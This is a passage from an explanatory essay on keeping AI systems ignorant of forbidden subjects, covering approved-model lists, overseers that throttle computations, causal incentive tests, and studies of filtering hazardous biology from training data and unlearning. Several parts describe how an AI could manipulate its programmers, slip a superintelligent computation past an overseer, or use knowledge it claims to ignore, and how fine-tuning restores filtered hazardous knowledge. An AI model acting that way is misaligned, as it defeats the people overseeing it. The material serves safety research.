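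Designers can list the only models that the AI is allowed to use for a subject. Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie would have such a list for minds. Suppose an AI for a transit network with 50 stops may model passengers only as the number of people who turn up at each stop each hour. That is 1,200 numbers a day, and none of them can represent why a woman is travelling or which flaws an auditor will miss. The AI may still learn how crowds behave on average.

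Allowing only listed models has an advantage over banning particular ones. If somebody invents a new way to describe beliefs, a ban may not cover it, but the list excludes it until someone adds it. The AI still has to recognise when it is modelling a person, or it won't know that the list applies.

In one design Arbital considers, an AI that can rewrite itself would have to notice whenever a problem was about to turn into modelling a mind, and hand the problem over to an approved model. It would have to do this every time, even when it was modelling something that people only partly affect. The AI might be allowed a richer model of its programmers' intentions, as long as that model was too crude to help it manipulate them.

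The other design doesn't improve itself, and its builders know all its algorithms. Human monitors must approve each new subject before the AI may model it, so it can't model "strategies for manipulating the programmers" unless someone approves that subject. This takes a lot of vigilance. Arbital raises the concern that an AI might try to open a new subject involving people every second. If each of those 86,400 daily requests took ten minutes to check, the designers would need 1,800 monitors working eight-hour shifts.

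Critics also doubt that such an AI could do much. In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano argued that an AI can't carry out instructions well unless it can predict the user well, because even "do no harm" depends on what the user would call harm. The reply was that an AI could avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large ones it expects, so that people could check them. For example, it might make a burrito without predicting what anyone would think about the long-term effect of burrito-making AIs on society.

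The reply seems right about burritos but less convincing about transit systems, which affect people in so many ways that they could hardly check every report. Christiano also argued that predicting people badly isn't very dangerous, since even a crude model predicts that users don't want to die. If he is right, a crude model on the approved list might be enough to prevent the worst mistakes.

### Can the rest of the AI rebuild a banned model?

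A list of approved models restricts the part of the AI that is supposed to model people, but the rest of the AI might learn to model them too, as Yudkowsky feared with the basement.

The theorem about world models mentioned earlier is relevant here. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an AI that can pursue many different goals, some with a long sequence of steps. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state of the world to another, n the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ the AI's maximum shortfall compared with the best possible agent. An inspector who sees only which actions the AI chooses for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

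|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The inspector gives the AI goals it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. The AI's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and many such choices narrow down the probabilities.

Suppose an auditor accepts a certain kind of design half the time. If the AI can handle goals of 101 steps and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the inspector's estimate of that rate will be within 0.075 of the true value. For goals of 1,001 steps, the estimate will be within 0.024.

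If an AI is good at long plans that depend on how people react, its choices contain an accurate model of those reactions, even if the approved component contains only passenger counts. The theorem implies a model of people only when the AI is good at goals that involve them, so it doesn't imply that an AI that is good only at designing materials contains one.

Richens and colleagues assume that the AI can see the whole state of a finite world whose rules don't change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to AIs that see only part of the world, and shows that it also holds for less general agents. The AI can still be badly wrong about rare events. If the auditor reacts a certain way only once in 10,000 times, the error bound can be much larger than that probability.

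Richens and colleagues also prove an exception. An AI that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action needs to know which action is best, but its choices may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, such as how likely that action is to succeed. Designers who want to avoid a hidden model of people could therefore restrict the AI to immediate goals, but that AI couldn't plan a transit system. It could also still have a model that its choices don't reveal.

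The approved models can also leak information. Researchers have studied this in *concept bottleneck models*, which score an input on a fixed list of human concepts and then make a prediction from the scores. For example, a program that identifies birds might score wing colour and beak shape before it names the species. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that the scores held much more information than the concepts, even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task. Adding random concepts to the list increased the leakage, and none of the three remedies it examined fully stopped it.

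The exact value of a score can carry the extra information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, but a score with three decimal places has about 1,000 possible values and can carry almost 10 bits. In the transit AI, the last few digits of a passenger count of 412.037 could encode something unrelated to passengers. One remedy is to round the scores to yes or no, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc way to create a bottleneck.

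Rounding does not stop information that bypasses the concepts. Some concept models have a bypass that carries information straight from the input to the prediction, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats this bypass as a direct route for leakage. A behaviourist genie has a large bypass, because everything outside its models of people is unrestricted.

The designers could add an overseer to watch the unrestricted part. In *Failures of throttling logical information*, the AI must ask the overseer for permission before it runs a computation. Let H be how a particular person will respond, and let K be everything the AI has computed so far. The overseer refuses any computation X whose result x would make P(H | K, X = x) much sharper than P(H | K). Because it judges each computation by what the result reveals, the overseer is meant to catch a forbidden computation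 even if the AI rewrites it in another form.

The post that proposed this also explains why it fails. An approved computation might contain a superintelligence, which could search for results that the overseer wrongly judges harmless and use them to help the AI model the person. The overseer would also block useful work, because doing anything useful for people is informative about them. A good design for a cancer drug, for example, shows the overseer what sort of design the person would accept. But an overseer that could already predict the person perfectly would approve everything, because no result could improve its predictions. And an AI might not need a detailed model to manipulate people, because simple methods can find what works if they have enough data about human behaviour.

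### Letting the AI know a fact but not use it

The designers could stop trying to keep the AI ignorant and require only that its decisions not depend on the forbidden fact. To check this, they need to know how facts could influence the decisions.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use *causal influence diagrams* for this. A diagram has nodes for facts about the world, for the AI's decision and for what the AI is trying to achieve. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the AI observes that fact. In one of their examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades:

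- race → high school → quality of education → grade
- high school → predicted grade
- gender → predicted grade
- grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

The program's decision is the grade it predicts, and its goal is accuracy. It has access to each applicant's high school and gender. At this imaginary university, gender doesn't affect grades.

A fact has *value of information* if the AI could do better by knowing it before it decides. The graphical test has three steps:

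1. Add an arrow from the fact to the decision, as if the AI could observe it.
2. Trace every path from the fact to the goal, ignoring the direction of the arrows.
3. Check whether the AI's other observations and the decision itself block every path. If they do, the fact has no value of information.

A path is blocked if it passes through a node on this list, unless two arrows on the path point into that node. A path is also blocked if two of its arrows point into the same node and neither that node nor any node it leads to is on the list.

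Race passes this test because its only path to the grade runs through the high school, which the program already receives as an input. If some path is open, the fact has value for at least some of the numbers that could be attached to the diagram, though perhaps not the actual ones. Improving the test would require more information than the diagram contains.

The test shows which facts an AI has a reason to seek. Race adds nothing, so the program is indifferent to learning it rather than averse to it.

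But its predictions still depend on race. If an applicant had been of another race, she might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. Everitt and colleagues test for this separately by removing the arrows from observations that don't help the AI, such as gender, and checking whether any chain of arrows still leads from the fact to the decision. Here the chain race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the best policy may have to respond to race.

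They suggest hiding the high school from the program, which breaks the chain. Now the predictions don't depend on race, but race would improve them if the program could find it out, so it has value of information. The basement has the same structure. Suppose an AI forecasts your electricity bill, and a flood affects the bill only by making the pump run:

| What the AI sees | Reason to look in the basement? | Does the forecast depend on the flood? |
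|---|---|---|
| How long the pump ran | No | Yes |
| Nothing about the pump | Yes | No |

The designers can get "no" in both columns by changing the goal. If they reward the AI only for forecasting what you spend on lighting, and floods don't affect that spending, the AI has no reason to look or to let its forecast depend on the flood. But the designers then don't get a forecast of the whole bill.

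An AI can pass this test while knowing the forbidden facts. If it has watched the water rise on the basement camera, it passes as long as it would make the same decisions if the basement were dry. A considerable advantage is that the designers don't have to define K, the measure of what the AI knows. But the AI still has the forbidden knowledge, which a thief could extract or the AI could use if its goals change.

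Using Everitt and colleagues' tests requires knowing the causal relationships involved. They acknowledge that their diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives and are hard to use when causal relationships change over time. The tests also cover only one decision at a time and concern the best policies for a given goal. A real AI may behave differently, so designers also have to check whether it can keep a fact it knows from affecting its decisions.

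Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine language models to answer 477 forecasting questions using only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions concerned events probably covered in the models' training data, and others concerned events after that data ended. If a model can ignore what it knows, it should do about equally well on both.

The models did better on events they had probably read about than on other events, and the instruction closed 48% of that gap. It closed the most for business questions (91%) and the least for politics (33%). You couldn't detect the problem by reading the models' reasoning. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't mention any later event.

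The later questions may have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. They scored the forecasts by squared error, so lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly worse on events that neither had seen. This is good evidence that the models were using what they knew, though it comes from only one pair of models.

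The experiment tested only instructions. Training a model to ignore a fact might work better, and so might keeping the fact in a component with no connection to the decision. But it would be a mistake to accept an AI's assurance that it isn't using something it knows.

### Which boundary suits which purpose

The reasons for wanting an information-averse AI call for different boundaries:

| Purpose | Most suitable boundary | What can still go wrong |
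|---|---|---|
| Protecting one person's secrets | differential privacy | other people's records reveal the secret |
| Preventing mind crime | approved models only | the rest of the AI runs a detailed model of a person |
| Not modelling distant superintelligences | approved models only | the AI models one under another description |
| Keeping audits independent | decisions that don't depend on the auditors' tastes | the AI picks up those tastes from its task |
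| Preventing manipulation | approved models only | crude models turn out to be enough |
| Keeping weapon recipes from users | a ban on sources | the AI works out the recipe from permitted chemistry |

Non-dependence wouldn't prevent mind crime, because an AI could simulate a suffering person, ignore the result and still meet the requirement. It works better for audits, because an audit stays independent if the AI knows the auditors' tastes but never lets them affect a design. Banning data from those particular auditors would also help, and is much more practical than banning data about people in general.

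For weapons, non-dependence is a poor choice if the developer publishes the model, since anyone can retrain it to use the information it contains. Differential privacy fails when a weapon's recipe appears in many documents. Developers ban the sources when they filter hazardous text out of the training data. This doesn't guarantee that the AI can't deduce the recipe, but the AI would at least have to work out the chemistry itself.

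## What has happened when developers tried to keep a category out of a model?

Developers have tried to keep knowledge of weapons out of language models, mostly by removing text from the training data. None of the resulting models is information-averse. A model that never saw a paper on engineering viruses during training will still readily read one if a user pastes it in. These experiments therefore don't show how to give an AI a preference for staying ignorant, but they are good evidence about defining what knowledge is forbidden, because the developers had to turn a worry about weapons into a rule that a computer could apply to hundreds of millions of documents.

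### Turning a hazard into exam questions

Most of this work depends on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Ronchetti used. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote the test at a cost of over $200,000. The paper lists 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cyberattacks and 412 on chemistry. Even this list isn't fixed, since Ronchetti's version had 1,987 questions on cyberattacks and a later experiment used 1,273 on biology.

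The experts first described the stages of an attack, from choosing a weapon to releasing it. They then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

A public exam on how to build a weapon would itself help people build one, so the test leaves out the most dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three tiers:

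- **General knowledge**, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep.
- **Expert knowledge close to the hazard**, such as advanced virology, which WMDP asks about.
- **Instructions for weapons**, which WMDP leaves out.

They hope that a model without the middle tier will also lack the top tier, because the middle tier contains precursors and components of the hazardous knowledge. This is a rough version of deep unlearning that uses expert judgement instead of rules of inference.

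The experts also had to judge where the middle tier began and ended. They included 345 questions on viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers adapt to carry genes into cells. Doctors use them in gene therapy, but the group thought wide public access to this knowledge would do little good and could do harm. For cyberattacks, they mostly left out defensive knowledge. They published the chemistry questions but didn't try to make a model unlearn the subject, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

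Experts also removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used these to check the public questions. Two models scored about as well on the removed questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the middle tier can stand in for more dangerous knowledge. But both sets came from the same process, so the check can't reveal kinds of hazard that the experts never thought of.

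### From questions to a filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, to find out whether filtering could keep WMDP's biology out. They acknowledge that a real developer would have to define carefully what is acceptable, and that they avoided this problem by taking WMDP as their target. Their filter works like this:

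1. Start with 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had collected as hazardous, including the ones behind the exam questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology.
2. Ask a language model to read 15,231 of the hazardous papers and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. Ask it again whether each term is relevant to biological risk.
3. Keep a term only if hazardous papers account for at least 40% of its uses. This leaves a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
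4. Flag every document that contains two or more of these terms.
5. Either remove every flagged document, or pass the flagged documents to a second program, a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples, and remove those it judges hazardous.

The models trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more questions and answers. The strong filter, which used only the blocklist, removed 8.42% of the documents (about 35 million) in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter also used the classifier in the second stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

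The classifier gives each document a probability of being hazardous, and the weak filter removed anything above 0.0105 (about 1%). O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the classifier in both stages and a threshold of 0.5. That filter removed only 0.94% of the first-stage documents. So two filters built from the same hazardous papers differed by a factor of nine in how much of the web they put in the category.

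Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started from a "constitution", a document that sets out what counts as harmful. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compares six ways to identify it. One method gave the constitution to a large model and asked it to flag violations. Another trained a much smaller model on labelled examples. Methods that needed less computation looked for telltale pairs of words or the names of hazardous things.

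They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they made some. A version of Claude without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, and they counted its answers as harmful. Ordinary answers to chemistry and biology questions counted as harmless. They scored each method by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful and recall is the share of harmful documents that the method flags. The large model with the constitution scored 0.96 and the small trained model scored 0.94.

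On real training data, the small model did better alone than with the large model as a second check. With both, the filter slightly *increased* the finished model's score on hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the invented ones, and that harm may be too subtle to specify with simple instructions but easier to learn from examples. This is only one comparison, but it's discouraging for anyone hoping to give an AI a written description of what to avoid. Tan and Gong had worried that such descriptions would be vague, and here even a detailed one worked less well than examples.

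Companies seldom publish this much about the models they release. OpenAI filtered the training data of a model with public weights for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about training. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several developers had disclosed by August 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how much they had removed or how they had measured success, so outsiders can't tell exactly what these companies counted as harmful.

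### What the filtered models did not learn

Anthropic's filter lowered the model's score on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of other knowledge at this filter setting. But because the lead was small to begin with, we can't tell from this result how well the filter would work on a model that knows far more.

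The size of the effect in *Deep Ignorance* depends on how the model is tested. WMDP's biology questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, and three other language models got at least half right without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a harder set by removing the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. They also made a version that gives the model the question with each of the four answers separately, and counts the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as its choice.

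| Test of hazardous biology | No filter | Strong filter | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 46% |
| 868 questions that are harder to guess | 43.20% | 34.68% | 47% |
| 1,076 questions with the options shown separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | all of it |

Depending on which of these measures is used, the filter removed about half of the model's hazardous knowledge or all of it. As with Ronchetti's models, the tests use different criteria for what counts as knowledge.

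Filtering did better than unlearning when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the hazardous knowledge. They trained the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted relearning the material for far longer than models with the best earlier defences. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge in filtered models, but it did in unfiltered models protected by *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text. This fits the earlier evidence that unlearning often leaves knowledge in place, while filtering leaves much less to recover.

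They concede that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Getting good training material may be harder. WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble, and they cover only the middle tier.

O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then mixed the results into the second stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to use clues in the wording of the answers.

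### Banning too much

On a test set of roughly 10,800 hazardous and 19,500 harmless papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98.2% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It missed about 190 hazardous documents and flagged about 13,500 harmless ones. Many of the harmless documents were hard cases, such as papers on general biology, so the blocklist flags a much smaller share of ordinary web pages.

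Some of the real documents that the weak filter removed have little or nothing to do with weapons:

- a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19;
- an encyclopedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the organisers called off because of the pandemic;
- a programmer's question about how to make software harder to reverse-engineer;
- a set of sentences to translate into French, one of them about drought monitoring.

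The blocklist includes broad terms such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", which helps explain the mistakes about the pandemic. The classifier was trained only on English, which may explain the French.

Removing all this did surprisingly little damage to general performance on average. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 44.92% to 43.21%. The weak filter lowered it only to 44.82%, and that model's average over four general tests was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so the training data still contained plenty of science.

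A model's average score can barely change even when it loses much of its knowledge of one subject, though. Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method along with WMDP and tried it on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost most of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security.

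The way they specified the category explains why. For each of several keywords, such as "bioterrorism", they compared the model's internal signals when told that it was a novice at the subject with its signals when told that it was an expert. The difference is a direction, h, that points from expertise towards ignorance. Let M₀(x) be the original model's signals for a text x, and M(x) the new model's. For each hazardous text, training minimises

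‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖²,

where c sets how far to push. For texts the model should still understand, training minimises ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖², which keeps the signals where they were.

The second group of texts consisted of encyclopedia articles on many subjects. Li and colleagues had also collected general biology papers, which would have given the model examples from just outside the category. They left these papers out because the method worked better when the two groups had clearly different content. The model therefore had examples from deep inside the forbidden category and far outside it, but very few from near the boundary. It lost its knowledge of introductory virology because that material is much more like the first group than the second.

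### Filtering words instead of documents

Suppose a developer wants to keep medical knowledge out of a model, and the training data includes a 100,000-word memoir with 2,000 words about the author's cancer treatment. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep the 2,000 medical words or throw away the 98,000 harmless ones.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid this choice by removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous abilities. They aimed to keep medical knowledge out of the models while preserving knowledge of biology.

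A classifier first labels each token as medical or not. The developer can then leave the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them. This keeps the sentences intact but may let the model learn something about medicine. Alternatively, the developer can replace each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it but has to read incomplete sentences.

To compare filtering by token with filtering by document, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the share of text they removed from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering by token did less damage to the models' ability in biology.

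The study measured a filter's strength by its slowdown, meaning how many times as much computing power a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. For the largest models, filtering by document gave a slowdown of about 30, and replacing tokens with blanks gave more than 7,000. Both slowdowns grew with model size. On two medical exams the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They could still produce medical words when asked health questions, but the models with token filtering answered correctly only about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

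One of Rathi and Radford's results counts against the earlier worry that a model with no concept of a tiger can't notice when a conversation turns to tigers. When they trained models to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered one. It seems a model can recognise a subject without knowing much about it. The medical questions may instead have been easy to spot because they were full of unfamiliar words, in which case a question in plain language might get past. Either way, the training taught the models to refuse to answer, which is very different from not wanting to learn.

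### Banning too little

The blocklist missed 1.8% of the hazardous documents in the test set. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't label enough of the real training data to measure how many it missed there. A few missed documents matter more if a model can learn a lot from them.

A model can sometimes learn a lot from the traces of an excluded category that remain in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall the case of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that trained on documents in English. Some of those documents quoted a little French, and users could get basic French out of the finished model. This happened even though "written in English" is a much clearer category for whole documents than "hazardous biology".

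Information can get past a cutoff date, even though a date seems like a clear boundary. Some researchers train language models only on text from before a chosen year, to keep out information about later events. Suppose the cutoff is the end of 1930. A library catalogue may list a 1955 reprint of an 1890 novel under 1890, even though its introduction mentions the Second World War. An old diary may have footnotes by a modern editor. If a collection has 5 million books and one in a thousand has the wrong date or later notes, 5,000 books could expose the model to information from after the cutoff.

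The developer can look for such books by searching for words that nobody used before the cutoff. To check the finished model, the developer can ask about many later events that nobody could have foreseen and compare its score with chance. Foreseeable events make a weaker test because the model might guess correctly. For example, it could guess that Franklin Roosevelt won the American presidential election of 1932, since he was already governor of New York in 1930. The developer could also measure how well the model predicts news reports from each year. If it predicts reports from 1935 as well as those from 1925, text from after the cutoff has probably leaked into its training data.

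Even if every document were dated correctly, the cutoff wouldn't cleanly separate permitted facts from forbidden ones. Long before 1930, astronomers had calculated the dates of eclipses far into the future, so a model trained only on permitted documents can still give the dates of some later eclipses. Like any ban on sources, the cutoff restricts the training documents without determining what a model can learn from them.

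A developer who worries about leaks can lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can be very effective this way if the developer has enough computing power for training. But a lower threshold also removes more text wrongly, which is the first kind of error.

### When somebody supplies the answer later

A filter controls only what a model learns in training. To test whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied later, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of hazardous papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they could understand the material and use it.

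Circuit breaking helped here, because it interferes with a model's handling of hazardous text even when the text contains the answer. A model with both protections hadn't learned the material and was also bad at reading it. Its behaviour was probably the closest that any of these models came to that of an information-averse AI, although it had no more preference for ignorance than the others. But every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on hazardous papers and then gave them the summaries.

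O'Brien later wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he worried companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Chen and colleagues left open how much of the lost ability a user could restore through a prompt or further training.

This weakness can be useful when a model stays on the developer's own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the hazardous knowledge in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users, such as virologists. Li and colleagues similarly propose giving ordinary customers the unlearned model and approved customers the original. Access then depends on who is asking as well as on the subject, so the developer has to check users' identities and intentions.

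### Why biology may be an easy case

Filtering has worked less well against offensive language. Other researchers found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A technical fact is precise and appears in only a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, whereas a tendency to be rude doesn't depend on any particular document.

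Unlearning experiments support the same conclusion. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found that a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. A method designed for toxicity, which changed many layers of the model at once, reduced it by 6–24%.

This is a problem for the plan to exclude models of people, because psychology is much more like toxicity than virology: knowledge of it is spread through nearly everything people write. A blocklist of 6,178 terms can cover most of a narrow technical field, but it is hard to imagine one that would remove psychology and leave enough text to train on.

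AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, a newsletter about a 2026 research project, points out that you can't teach a model biology without touching on virology.

### Which side is virology on?

MMLU includes a set of questions on virology. The experiments on hazardous knowledge disagree about what a good model should do with them:

| Experiment | How it treats MMLU's virology questions |
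|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | knowledge to keep |
| O'Brien and colleagues | left out when measuring damage |
| Rathi and Radford | knowledge to remove, as part of medicine |

Suppose a model loses all its virology and nothing else. By the first standard, this is serious damage; by the second, it is no damage; and by the third, it is a partial success. O'Brien and colleagues had a sensible reason to leave out the virology questions, which overlap heavily with WMDP. But a filter is most likely to remove too much in subjects that overlap with the forbidden category, so leaving those subjects out may make it look more precise than it is.

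The same thing happens on the hazardous side, where WMDP's questions determined which papers counted as hazardous, and the blocklist's terms came from those papers. The finished model was then tested on WMDP. Chen and colleagues also used WMDP's questions both to make harmful documents for testing their classifiers and to test the models. Atil and colleagues still treat a lower score on WMDP as better unlearning. If WMDP's experts overlooked some kind of hazard, a filter built this way could let it through, and the model would still pass the test.

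## Which boundaries still hold as the reasoner gets stronger?

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained were much weaker reasoners than today's leading systems. A stronger AI might work out from the same filtered text what those models couldn't. That depends partly on the AI's ability and partly on whether the text contains enough information to settle the question.

### The limit on what reasoning can extract

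Suppose the AI must not learn the four-digit combination of your safe, and all 10,000 combinations are equally likely. The AI then reads a letter in which you mention that the combination is a square number. Only 100 of the combinations are squares, from 0000 (0²) to 9801 (99²). How much the AI learns from the letter depends on how hard it thinks:

| What the AI does with the letter | Combinations left | Uncertainty |
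|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Notices that squares end only in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9 | 6,000 | 12.6 bits |
| Works out the 22 pairs of digits that squares can end in | 2,200 | 11.1 bits |
| Lists all the squares | 100 | 6.6 bits |

More thought won't take the AI below 6.6 bits, because the letter fits all 100 squares equally well. That figure is the residual uncertainty. In general, if X is the answer to the forbidden question and E is the permitted information, the residual uncertainty is the conditional entropy

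H(X | E) = −Σ P(x, e) log₂ P(x | e),

where the sum covers every answer x and everything e that the AI might have been told. P(x | e) is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give x. A real reasoner may give it some other probability, Q(x | e). Its average uncertainty, measured by how much the true answer surprises it, then has two parts:

−Σ P(x, e) log₂ Q(x | e) = H(X | E) + D.

D measures how far Q is from P and is never negative. For an AI that ignores the letter, half of the 13.3 bits are residual uncertainty, H(X | E), and the other half are D. Better reasoning can reduce D to zero, but it can't change H(X | E).

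This limit applies only to a fixed body of information. If the AI can try combinations on the safe, it learns something new from each attempt, and a more capable AI is usually better at choosing informative attempts. The limit also holds only on average. If a basement camera works one day in a hundred, the average uncertainty about a flood stays high, but the AI can see the flood on the day the camera works.

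### Four kinds of forbidden fact

A boundary that depends on H(X | E) lasts longer than one that depends on D, so forbidden facts fall into four kinds:

| Kind of fact | Example | Residual uncertainty | How long the boundary holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | a random 128-bit key | all of it | permanently, unless new evidence arrives |
| Costly | the prime factors of a 600-digit number | none | until someone has enough computing power or a better method |
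| Widespread | how people respond to flattery | very little | not at all, if the AI learns from what people write |
| Nearby | who Camila's child is | none | not at all, once the AI can manage a few steps |

No amount of intelligence is enough to work out an open fact. If you toss a fair coin 128 times to make a key and show nobody, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, all equally likely. But a fact can look open when it isn't. If a program makes the key from the date and time in seconds, and the AI knows which year that was, only about 32 million keys are possible, which is 25 bits of uncertainty instead of 128.

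Once the key has been used, an AI that has a long enough message in both its plain and encrypted forms could in principle work out the key, because normally only one fits. Trying every key would still take about 11 trillion years, even at a billion billion keys a second.

Estimates of how long a cipher would take to break assume that nobody finds a better method. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a 129-digit number as a challenge and estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. A team with several hundred volunteers factored it in 1994. A large enough quantum computer could factor much longer numbers quickly, although nobody has built one yet.

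Widespread facts, such as facts about human psychology, appear in too many sources to hide, but they don't always settle particular cases. An AI may know that flattery works on most people without knowing whether it works on the auditor who will check its design.

Designers who let the AI learn facts close to a forbidden one are relying on it to reason badly. A weak model may learn that Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband without connecting the two facts, but designers should not expect a stronger successor to miss the connection.

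### Believing a theorem before proving it

An AI could settle any fact that is nearby or takes a lot of computation by thinking alone. Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such facts. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Any true statement about the 87,653rd digit of π follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes what a reasoner with limited time could believe instead.

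"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 80 cents. Every day, a slow process proves a few more theorems, and traders look for prices that are wrong. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is fast if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

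Suppose a simple program prints an endless list of theorems, each much harder to prove than the one before, and the reasoner keeps pricing the new ones at 80 cents. A trader who spots the pattern can buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy another, making 20 cents each time forever. A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so its prices for new theorems on the list must approach $1. If φₙ is the nth theorem and Pₙ gives the prices on day n, then

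Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

The reasoner therefore comes to believe the theorems long before anyone proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

Limiting which proofs an AI may carry out may not stop it from learning a forbidden fact. An AI that never derived whether 333 is prime could still be almost certain that it isn't, after noticing that other numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 are divisible by 3.

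Facts that take a lot of computation to work out can stay hidden for a while, even from an idealised reasoner, if they have no pattern it can use. Suppose some digits of π are so far along that the reasoner has no time to compute them, and there is no quick way to predict them. A logical inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. If it treats the other nine values the same way, it has 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the digit until it has time to work it out, even though the digit's residual uncertainty is zero.

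The theorems about logical inductors describe only what happens eventually, so designers can't use them to calculate how long a boundary will hold. A reasoner could believe nonsense for its first million days and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and note that it doesn't decide what to think about, which an information-averse AI would have to do.

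### Hints scattered through the training data

Language models also infer facts that their training data never states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact after developers had removed every document that states it. They gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about their distances and directions from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained small random errors.

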